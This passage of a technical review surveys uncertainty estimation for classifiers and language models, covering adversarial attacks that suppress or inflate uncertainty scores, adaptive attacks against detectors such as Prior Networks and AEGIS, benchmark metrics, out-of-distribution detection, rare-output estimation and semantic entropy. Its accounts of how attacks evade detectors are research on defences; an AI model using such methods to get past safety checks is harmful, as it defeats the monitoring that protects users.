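| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Deep ensemble | 53% | about 40% | 59% | 76% |
| Deep ensemble trained on attacked images | 98% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

SNGP and DUQ lost nearly all of their ability to reject. DUE did much better here, but when Zeng and colleagues trained it on digits and then attacked pictures of letters, its rejection rate fell from 69% to 1%. A good result on one pair of data sets is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs in general.

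The row for the plain ensemble gives a rejection rate of 76% at 16 steps, but the true rate is at most about 40%. An attacker who may change a colour value by up to 16 steps may also change it by only four, so the images that fooled the ensemble at four steps were still available at 16. The attack failed to find them, which made the ensemble appear to recover as the limit rose. Zeng and colleagues used a weaker, single-step attack on the ensembles, to match how they had trained some of them.

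Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish two goals an attacker may have. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty so that a system or a person accepts answers that need checking. An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty, which makes the system useless on the attacked inputs and could, for example, give a hospital more cases than it can review. Only the overconfidence attack can produce a confident error.

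Ledda and colleagues ran only the overconfidence attack, on CIFAR-10, with changes of 1 to 8 colour steps. At eight steps, the variance across a five-network ensemble fell to around 0.000001, compared with 0.0001 for dropout. They were surprised to find ensembles the least robust of the methods they tried, since ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than dropout.

Another test mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 attacked images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never seen. As the attack's changes grew larger, the networks began to reject the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. Lowering the uncertainty threshold would therefore have discarded the useful answers first.

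### Prior Networks

Defenders can reply that these networks never learned to be uncertain about attacked images but could be trained to be. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) made the most direct case for such training.

A Prior Network returns a positive number for each label, called a concentration. Dividing each concentration by their sum gives the usual probabilities, and the sum represents how much evidence supports them. With two labels, the concentrations 90 and 10 give the first label a probability of 90%, as do 9 and 1, but the second prediction is less certain because its concentrations sum to 10 rather than 100. The network is trained to return large concentrations on familiar images and a concentration of 1 for every label on unfamiliar ones. A designer can therefore specify where the network should be uncertain, whereas a Bayesian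 neural network's uncertainty follows indirectly from its prior.

Malinin and Gales trained a network with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. They trained a second version that also used attacked images as unfamiliar examples. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the predicted label and kept the uncertainty below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images rejected equalled the share of attacks that succeeded.

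When attackers ignored the uncertainty score, their multi-step attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against an ordinary network and against dropout, up to 80% of the time against the plain Prior Network, and at most 15% of the time against the Prior Network trained on attacked images.

They also ran adaptive attacks, which many designers of detectors at the time did not. The attacker tried to swap the values of the two leading labels, which changes the answer but not the uncertainty. With changes of up to 40 colour steps, the attack produced the wrong label in almost every case for the ordinary network, in 45% of cases for the plain Prior Network and in 40% for the version trained on attacked images. The Prior Networks' AUROC for separating attacked from ordinary images fell by only about 10 percentage points. Attacks developed on one network failed altogether when tried on another.

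This is good evidence that the training makes attacks harder, but much weaker evidence about whether confident errors exist. The attacker aimed for one particular output, with the same concentrations in a different order, although any wrong label with low enough uncertainty would have been a confident error. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout had also failed because of a badly chosen goal. Malinin and Gales call for tests with stronger attacks. The strict property already fails in their own results, since up to 15% of the attacks that ignored the uncertainty score produced a confident error.

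### Adversarially trained networks

Standard adversarial training optimizes only for correct labels, not for uncertainty. Galil and El-Yaniv tried their attack on one such network and concluded that the training gave no significant protection. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 23 publicly available networks.

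They offer a theoretical reason to expect some protection. Suppose there are two labels, the first has a true probability $z$ at some input, and an attacker can move the network's probability for it up or down by $\beta$. The network then does best in training, under attack, if its probability for the unaltered input is

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1).$$

If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this gives 0.82, whereas an ordinary network would learn 0.9. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident than it should be on ordinary inputs, and an attacker who then adds 0.1 reaches only 0.92. The argument covers only two labels and assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between network and attacker. It also does not specify $\beta$, so it does not limit how far an attacker can push the confidence of a real network.

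Ledda and colleagues attacked 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 colour steps, and 8,000 from ImageNet, with changes of up to 4. They ran both kinds of attack on each image and measured the difference between the highest and lowest entropy they could reach. Without one network that had unreliable results, the average difference was between 0.34 and 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where entropy can range from 0 to 2.30. On ImageNet it was between 1.35 and 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

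After the overconfidence attack, 10 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and four of the eight ImageNet networks were still not overconfident on average. This improves on ordinary networks, but the improvement is in calibration, which is averaged over thousands of images.

The results for unfamiliar images bear more directly on confident errors. Six of the CIFAR-10 networks were tested on separating CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images of classes they weren't trained on. Without an attack, their AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84. After changes of up to 8 steps, it was between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks and 0.35 for the sixth, which was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones. Ledda and colleagues point out that most of the scores got worse but didn't collapse, whereas those of undefended networks do collapse.

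The results are less encouraging at a fixed threshold, which a user would have to choose. At a threshold that let the network answer 95% of the familiar images, between 51% and 70% of the unfamiliar ones passed even before any attack. Under attack, between 69% and 78% passed for five of the networks, and all of them passed for the sixth. Adversarial training limits how many more unfamiliar images an attacker can get past the threshold, but most of the failures occurred without an attack.

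### A detector from 2026

Designers have continued to propose detectors that combine several signals. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes one with three stages. First, a network classifies each image as ordinary or as one of five types of attack. The system then alters the image at random, such as by flipping or blurring it, and measures how much the classifier's predictions and internal values change. A final network turns these measurements into a decision with an uncertainty score, using concentrations much as a Prior Network does.

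On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, Boughdiri and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.7% and an AUROC of 92.1%. The test images come from the same six categories that the first stage learns to recognise, so these figures measure how well the system detects known types of attack, as the early tests of the ten detectors did.

In the threat model, the attacker has full access to the classifier under protection. That access alone does not make an attack adaptive, because an adaptive attacker also searches for images that the detector will accept. Boughdiri and colleagues list new kinds of adaptive attack among the remaining risks. Such an attacker might get past the random alterations by looking for an image that stays stable under most of them. Carlini and Wagner handled the randomness of dropout in the same way.

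### What a failed attack leaves open

Even one successful attack refutes the property for a given model, threshold and set of inputs, so a defence that stops 98% of attacks still fails. The designer can respond by lowering the uncertainty threshold until the model abstains on every known counterexample, provided that coverage stays high enough. The bird-or-bicycle rules similarly require each new defence to withstand every attack image already submitted. But the attacker can then search the new model for more counterexamples, and nothing guarantees that this process ends before coverage reaches zero.

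Refuting one design also doesn't refute others. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors, and Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to expect that others claiming high coverage can be broken too, but a new design could still work.

When an attack fails, either there is no confident error within its reach or the search missed one. Some of the searches clearly missed errors. Carlini and Wagner's second attack on dropout found confident errors that the first had not, and the ensemble that seemed to recover under larger changes must have had confident errors that the search did not find. Feng and colleagues' corrected attacks on Bayesian networks are another example.

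Ledda and colleagues had the same problem with the network they ranked first. Its entropy changed by only 0.149 on average, less than half the change for any other network. But its design produces misleading gradients, the slopes an attack follows to find a better image, so an attack that relies on them may stall wherever it starts. They marked the result as unreliable and suggested attacking the network with images developed against other networks.

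An evaluator can catch some of these failures. The search is at fault if the attack succeeds less often when larger changes are allowed, or if a simple attack beats one that is supposed to be stronger. Passing these checks makes a defence more credible, but it does not rule out errors that no known search method would find.

The contest would have had the same limitation, because the attackers would have tried only a tiny part of the set of all clear pictures of birds and bicycles. Each team could submit up to ten pictures a day, or 900 over the 90 days, after trying any number of others on its own computers. If a defence had survived, motivated people with full access to it would have failed to find a clear picture of a bird that it classified as a bicycle. For many purposes that would be better evidence than any test set, because the attackers would have adapted to the defence.

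Attacks are most informative when combined with certificates, because an attack gives a lower limit on how bad the worst case is and a certificate gives an upper limit. For Meinke and colleagues' certified discriminator, the two limits are nearly equal. For the dropout detector, the Prior Networks and the adversarially trained networks, these experiments give only the lower limit.

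## Benchmark measurements on image classifiers

Benchmarks measure how well a classifier's uncertainty score separates its errors from its correct answers on a fixed set of labelled images, whereas attackers search for the worst input they can reach. Benchmark measurements show how far ordinary classifiers are from having the no-confident-error property when nobody is attacking them, but they cannot establish that a classifier has it.

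### Four ways to score the same errors

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each label ten images and get three of them wrong. We rank each classifier's answers from most to least confident. A's errors are at positions 3, 9 and 10, and B's are at positions 6, 7 and 9. The table shows what happens as each classifier answers more images:

| Images answered | Errors by A | Selective risk of A | Errors by B | Selective risk of B |
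|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 9 | 2 | 22.2% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 30.0% | 3 | 30.0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is roughly the average of the selective risks, and lower is better. For A, the ten risks add up to 1.740, so the AURC is 0.174. For B, it is 0.134.

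Both classifiers, however, have an AUROC of 0.76. Pairing each of the three errors with each of the seven right answers gives 21 pairs, and both classifiers are more confident in the right answer in 16 of them.

Many benchmarks also report the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the classifier answers 95% of the images it gets right, then measures the share of its errors that also pass. (A "positive" here is an answer that passes, so a false positive is a missed error, not a false alarm.) With only seven right answers, all seven have to pass. A has to answer eight images to include them all, which lets through one of the three errors. B has to answer all ten images, which lets through all three errors.

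The two classifiers therefore have equal AUROC, but B has the better AURC and A has the better FPR95. Someone who cannot tolerate a confident error should choose B, because it answers five images before its first error and A answers two. None of the three scores directly measures this number.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC because it gives so much weight to the most confident errors. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of answered errors by the number of all images, including those the classifier declines. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the rate of undetected errors averaged over all thresholds. It depends only on the AUROC and the accuracy $a$:

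$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

For both A and B this is $0.238 \times 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.095$, so AUGRC cannot tell them apart.

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 uncertainty scores on six data sets, switching the evaluation metric from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the data sets. On CIFAR-10, one method had better accuracy and a better AUROC than a dropout method but a worse AURC, because of a handful of its 446 errors. Four of the errors were among the 27% of images it was most confident about. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

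This makes AUGRC a reasonable way to compare methods in general, since a few bad labels should not decide the ranking. But a single confident error barely changes AUGRC, as is also true of AUROC. On a test set of 10,000 images, an error at the top of the ranking adds about 0.001 to AURC and 0.0001 to AUGRC. Inspecting the most confident errors individually is more informative, and four images take only a minute to check.

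### Softmax confidence and its rivals

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline for detecting errors, which is to trust an answer more when its largest softmax value is higher. They showed that this separates right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. Researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives, but Kalita and Singh (2026) note in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that careful evaluations have found elaborate methods rarely beat the baseline.

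Kalita and Singh tested an alternative to softmax confidence that scores an answer by how stable it is under small changes to the image. They rotated each image slightly, changed its brightness and contrast, blurred it, added noise and compressed it. The score combined how often the label stayed the same with how little the confidence changed. In 201 evaluations, it was worse on average than softmax confidence at detecting errors on clean images for every family of models. For convolutional networks used as fixed feature extractors, the AUROC was 0.057 lower, and the method took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

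They also explain why. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest label scores on the original image, and let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes in the scores when someone alters the image. The label can change only if the runner-up gains on the leader by at least $\gamma$, which implies

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

Whether the label changes therefore depends on the gap and on the size of the movement. The gap is already in the network's original output, but the size of the movement takes extra computation. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, so that computation added almost no information. Kalita and Singh use the same inequality to certify that these alterations are unlikely to change a label, and the guarantee held in all 84 runs. But on one set of retinal scans, many of the wrong labels were stable.

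Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers that summarises the image and is passed to the last layer. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that softmax confidence reduces this list to a single number. In a network with 768 features, there are 767 independent directions in which a small change to the features can leave the confidence almost unchanged. A detector that uses the features directly could pick up some of these changes.

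The best-known detector of this kind uses the Mahalanobis distance. The designer computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary within a class. For an image with features $h(x)$, the uncertainty score is

$$u(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

Dividing by the usual variation gives unusual deviations more weight. If one feature normally varies by 1 and an unrelated one by 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to the closest training images instead of to averages.

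Designers built most of these detectors to recognise unfamiliar images. Shin and Kim tested how well they catch a network's errors on ImageNet classes when the images have changed, for instance through blur, noise or an artist's rendering. The table gives the average AUROC over 77 kinds and degrees of change for three networks:

| Uncertainty score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
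| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| TrustScore (distance to the nearest classes) | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on ViT-B/16, so it usually rated that network's errors as more trustworthy than its correct answers. Shin and Kim explain the generally poor results by arguing that distance in feature space mostly reflects how well the classes separate, which softmax confidence already measures. In one comparison, measuring distance within the predicted class instead of over all the training data improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with softmax confidence, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points.

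CANARY, their own method, is meant to isolate the part that is new. It first removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the image to the 100th nearest training image that the network correctly assigned to the predicted class. It then combines this distance with the softmax confidence, which gets 70% to 95% of the weight. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 test conditions across five networks, judged by how far each method's AURC exceeded that of an ideal ranking.

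The improvement is very consistent but small. On ViT-B/16, AUGRC fell from 0.0982 to 0.0980, so, averaged over all thresholds, the network still gave a wrong answer that the score did not catch on 9.8% of all images. On EfficientNet-B4, where CANARY helped most, this rate fell from 15.5% to 15.3%. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, which is the hardest case for any score based on the network's features.

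### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images can miss a classifier's errors. If a network trained on wildlife photographs labels an ordinary picture of a leopard as a jaguar, the detector would let the error through because the image is familiar. The detector can also flag images that the network classifies correctly. If a network trained on handwritten digits correctly classifies a typed 7, the detector would still flag the image as unfamiliar, and abstaining would only reduce coverage.

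Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose, or whether the features look unusual, rather than whether the image comes from a different source than the training data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may be confident that an aeroplane is a cat because the aeroplane has some feature that separates the two animals. The network had no reason to learn what distinguishes aeroplanes from both.

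A network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced much the same features for pictures of dogs as for pictures of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. In tests of 14 networks on ImageNet, using scores based on the label probabilities, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

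Some behaviour that their tests count as failure is good in a system that abstains. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and networks are often unsure which one to name. Uncertainty scores could barely distinguish these familiar multi-object photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of around 0.6. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers would be happy for the network to abstain on both.

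Common remedies help only in part. One is to train the network to be uncertain on a collection of unrelated images. Li, Lu and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new kinds of unrelated image but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar classes, such as noisy pictures that the network should still have recognised. Another is to add a label for "anything else". The same researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly gave that label to bottles and cans, but not to hamsters or mice.

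Larger networks learn more features, which makes unfamiliar images easier to detect. Li, Lu and colleagues estimated how well these features can separate familiar from unfamiliar images at best by training a simple classifier on examples of both. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar images, so it can hardly do better with the same features. Even with the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect on a set of unfamiliar images similar to ImageNet.

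### One score for errors, shift and attacks

A deployed classifier meets both familiar and unfamiliar images, and may also meet images altered to fool it. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) propose a single score for all three cases. Their method clusters the network's internal values at each of many layers and works out which labels usually go with each cluster. This gives each image a map of how the evidence for each label develops through the network. The score measures how closely a new image's map resembles the average map for training images that the network confidently and correctly gave the same label.

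The table shows AUROC for a transformer network trained on CIFAR-100:

| What the score has to detect | Softmax confidence | Multi-layer score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own errors | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Photographs of places | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| House numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| An attack that produces confident errors | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The Mahalanobis distance was best at recognising photographs of places and worst at catching the network's own errors, as one would expect if the two tasks differ. Softmax confidence was best at catching ordinary errors but nearly useless at detecting the attack. The multi-layer score did not do this badly on any of the tasks, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

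Capelli and colleagues also report FPR95 for ordinary errors, which is the share of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct answers. On this network, it was 55% with the multi-layer score and 57% with softmax confidence. The network classifies 86.64% of test images correctly. Out of 10,000 images, it would therefore answer about 8,231 correctly and 735 wrongly with the multi-layer score, a selective risk of 8.2%. Abstaining would remove only 601 of its 1,336 errors. On an older convolutional network, FPR95 with the multi-layer score was 63%.

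Detectors trained on examples of what they should catch can do very well on similar examples and fail on other kinds. Capelli and colleagues tested a version of the Mahalanobis method that learns how much weight to give each layer. After training on photographs of places, it detected new ones with an AUROC of 0.99. After training on house numbers instead, its AUROC on places was 0.03, which means it almost always rated photographs of places as more familiar than the familiar images. It also detected the network's errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56, even after training on such errors.

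If errors and unfamiliar images need different scores, a designer can use both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluate classifiers that answer only when an image passes two thresholds, one for familiarity and one for confidence in the label. They count every answer to an unfamiliar image as an error. The table compares AURC for softmax confidence alone with the best result from combining it with another score:

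| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet | Similar | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet | Very different | 0.098 | 0.077 |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because the number of unfamiliar images in the mix affects the result. The second score reduced the area by 15% and 21% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but by only 3% and 6% when they were similar to it.

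Part of this improvement arises because, at each coverage, they choose the best pair of thresholds for the test images themselves, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. To check how well thresholds carry over, they chose them with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then tested on handwritten digits. They measured the F1 score, which balances the share of answers that are right against the share of familiar images that get a right answer. The two thresholds scored 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 for softmax confidence alone and the 31.9 that two thresholds chosen on the digits would have scored. The advantage remained, but a user who does not know what unfamiliar images to expect gets much less than the benchmark suggests.

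Changing how the classifier was trained sometimes made a larger difference. Li, Sha and colleagues combined several existing techniques, including heavier distortion of the training images and averaging the weights during training. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7% and cut the AURC with similar unfamiliar images by 14%, using only softmax confidence as the score. Better accuracy does not guarantee a better ranking. Pasting patches of one training image into another raised accuracy by half a percentage point but increased the AURC from 0.202 to 0.258.

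### The distance from a perfect ranking

Under a perfect ordering, a classifier makes no errors until its coverage exceeds its accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot ask why real classifiers fall short of this. They define the selective classification gap $\Delta(c)$ as the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at coverage $c$. In the example with ten images, a perfect ordering would make A 100% accurate on the five images it is most confident about. A is only 80% accurate on them, so its gap at 50% coverage is 20 percentage points, while B's is zero.

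They prove that five terms together bound the gap measured on a test set:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

The Bayes term covers noise in the labels, and the approximation term covers the difference between the network and the best possible classifier. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong images to answer. The statistical term comes from the limited size of the test set, and the last term covers imperfect training and changes in the data. A's gap at 50% coverage is entirely ranking error, because swapping its third image for its sixth would close the gap.

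In the experiments, more expressive networks had smaller gaps. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap more than the other methods tested, because averaging reorders the answers.

Rabanser and Papernot also suggest looking for ranking error by training a second model to predict when the classifier is wrong. If it predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, a better ranking is available. If it does not, the ranking may be close to the best possible, or the second model may have missed a pattern in the errors.

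### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a classifier makes no confident errors at all on a test. If its true rate of confident errors is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean test satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 10,000 tests produce no confident errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such errors is 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000. One confident error would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. An evaluator would need three billion tests with no confident errors to lower the limit to one in a billion.

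The count $n$ includes the images on which the classifier abstained. If it answered only half of the $n$ images, the limit on its selective risk is twice as high, at 6 in 10,000 answers. The evaluator must also fix the threshold before the test, because anyone who sees the results first can report no errors by placing the threshold just above the most confident error. Classifier A would then answer two images out of ten, with no errors.

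The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the test images. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a rare kind of road sign, and the classifier confidently misclassifies every such image. A test of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing none. If the classifier is then used in a country where one image in 100 shows such a sign, it will make confident errors on 1% of its inputs, and the clean test would have given no warning.

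### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some errors may be too harmful to ignore but too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate the probability of a rare output without having to observe it. They used small language models, for which they could specify the distribution of inputs exactly, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular word or word fragment as its next output when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

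The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have returned zero.

Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an event has probability one in a million, and the evaluator samples from a distribution that makes each input that triggers it 100,000 times as likely. The event then has probability one in ten, so it happens about 100 times in 1,000 samples. Each occurrence counts as 1/100,000, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.00001 / 1{,}000$, or one in a million.

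Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the event, so it has the same weakness as an attack. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that needs no such inputs. It records the model's internal values on random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the rare output. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. It also assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

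Estimating the probability of an output can be easy even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input with a chosen output. We can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often fails to find any input that triggers the rarest outputs and then returns an estimate of zero. They propose a method that starts with a population of typical internal values and works in stages. Each stage keeps the values closest to producing the output, replaces the rest with copies of those, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall back. If each of seven stages keeps a tenth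 of the population, the estimate is $0.1^7$, or one in ten million. The method relies on a fitted model of which internal values are typical, so errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

Which method is best depends on the cost of being wrong. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is 6.7 if the estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 if it is ten times too high. An estimate of zero makes the score infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise estimates that are too low. When both kinds of mistake cost about the same, their staged method did better than the method of recombining internal values on two of the three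 models and about equally well on the third. When estimates that were too low cost much more, recombining could do better, because it tended to overestimate.

Applying these methods to the confident errors of an image classifier would require a formal description of the images the classifier will receive and a rule for deciding whether each answer is wrong. A generative model could supply the images. For the rule, Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could judge the output, as when one language model checks another's code for bugs. The estimate would then be the probability that the second model judges an answer wrong, so it would exclude every error that both models make.

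## Language models: uncertainty about wrong answers

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36.

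A low probability does not always mean that an answer is likely to be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". If a model divides its probability evenly among these wordings, each gets only a third, although the answer they share has a probability of 1. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities.

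A designer can compute an uncertainty score from token probabilities or from the confidence level the model outputs when prompted for one. The designer can also sample several answers and measure how well they agree, or train a small second network, called a probe, to predict errors from the model's internal values.

Errors are harder to define when an answer is partly right. A biography with twenty true claims and one false one is wrong by a strict standard, but a model that abstained on every such text would produce few biographies. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) therefore assigns a confidence to each claim. In an audit of 100 biographical claims, 83 were supported, five were contradicted and 12 had too little evidence either way. Average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones. One of the five contradicted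 claims had a confidence of at least 0.90, so it would pass a threshold of 0.90.

Automatic grading can also count correct, confident answers as errors. In the same work, exact matching treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. One reference answer wrongly gave Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam tennis titles, so the grader marked a model wrong for correctly answering eight. Fixing such cases raised measured accuracy by three or four percentage points and made the models look much better calibrated.

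### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues designed a score for errors that they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, with random sampling switched on.
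2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model can judge.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy over the groups.

If $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of group $c$ for question $x$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\ln P(c \mid x).$$

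If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can take their place. Suppose five samples come out as follows:

| Sampled answer | Group |
|---|---|
| KRAS G12C. | A |
| It targets KRAS G12C. | A |
| Sotorasib acts on the G12C form of KRAS. | A |
| KRAS G12D. | B |
| The target is KRAS G12D. | B |

Group A has a share of 0.6 and group B a share of 0.4, so the semantic entropy is $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give $\ln 5 = 1.609$. That value would be the same if all five sentences meant G12C, although the semantic entropy would then be zero.

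Farquhar and colleagues tested the score on six models and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The method needs no labelled examples, so it also worked on unfamiliar kinds of question, where a classifier trained on the model's internal values got worse.

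The method also raises false alarms, though these only reduce coverage. When one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method put these in different groups and flagged the answer.

### Errors that repeat

Now suppose that all five samples give G12D. They form a single group with a share of 1, so the entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$. This is the lowest possible score, and the model gets the same score when it gives the right answer five times. Any threshold that rejects the repeated error therefore rejects every answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address systematic errors, such as common misconceptions that a model learned from its training data.

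Some errors also look consistent by luck. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving it in all ten samples.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's main answer, and that answer is wrong. They then tested how well several scores separate these errors, and all other errors, from right answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

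| Uncertainty score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Semantic entropy detected ordinary errors better than all the other scores except the combined probe, but it was close to chance on self-consistent errors. Its AUROC on those errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions. It can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary between samples, while self-consistent errors do not.

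Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, the errors that remain may therefore be harder to catch by sampling.

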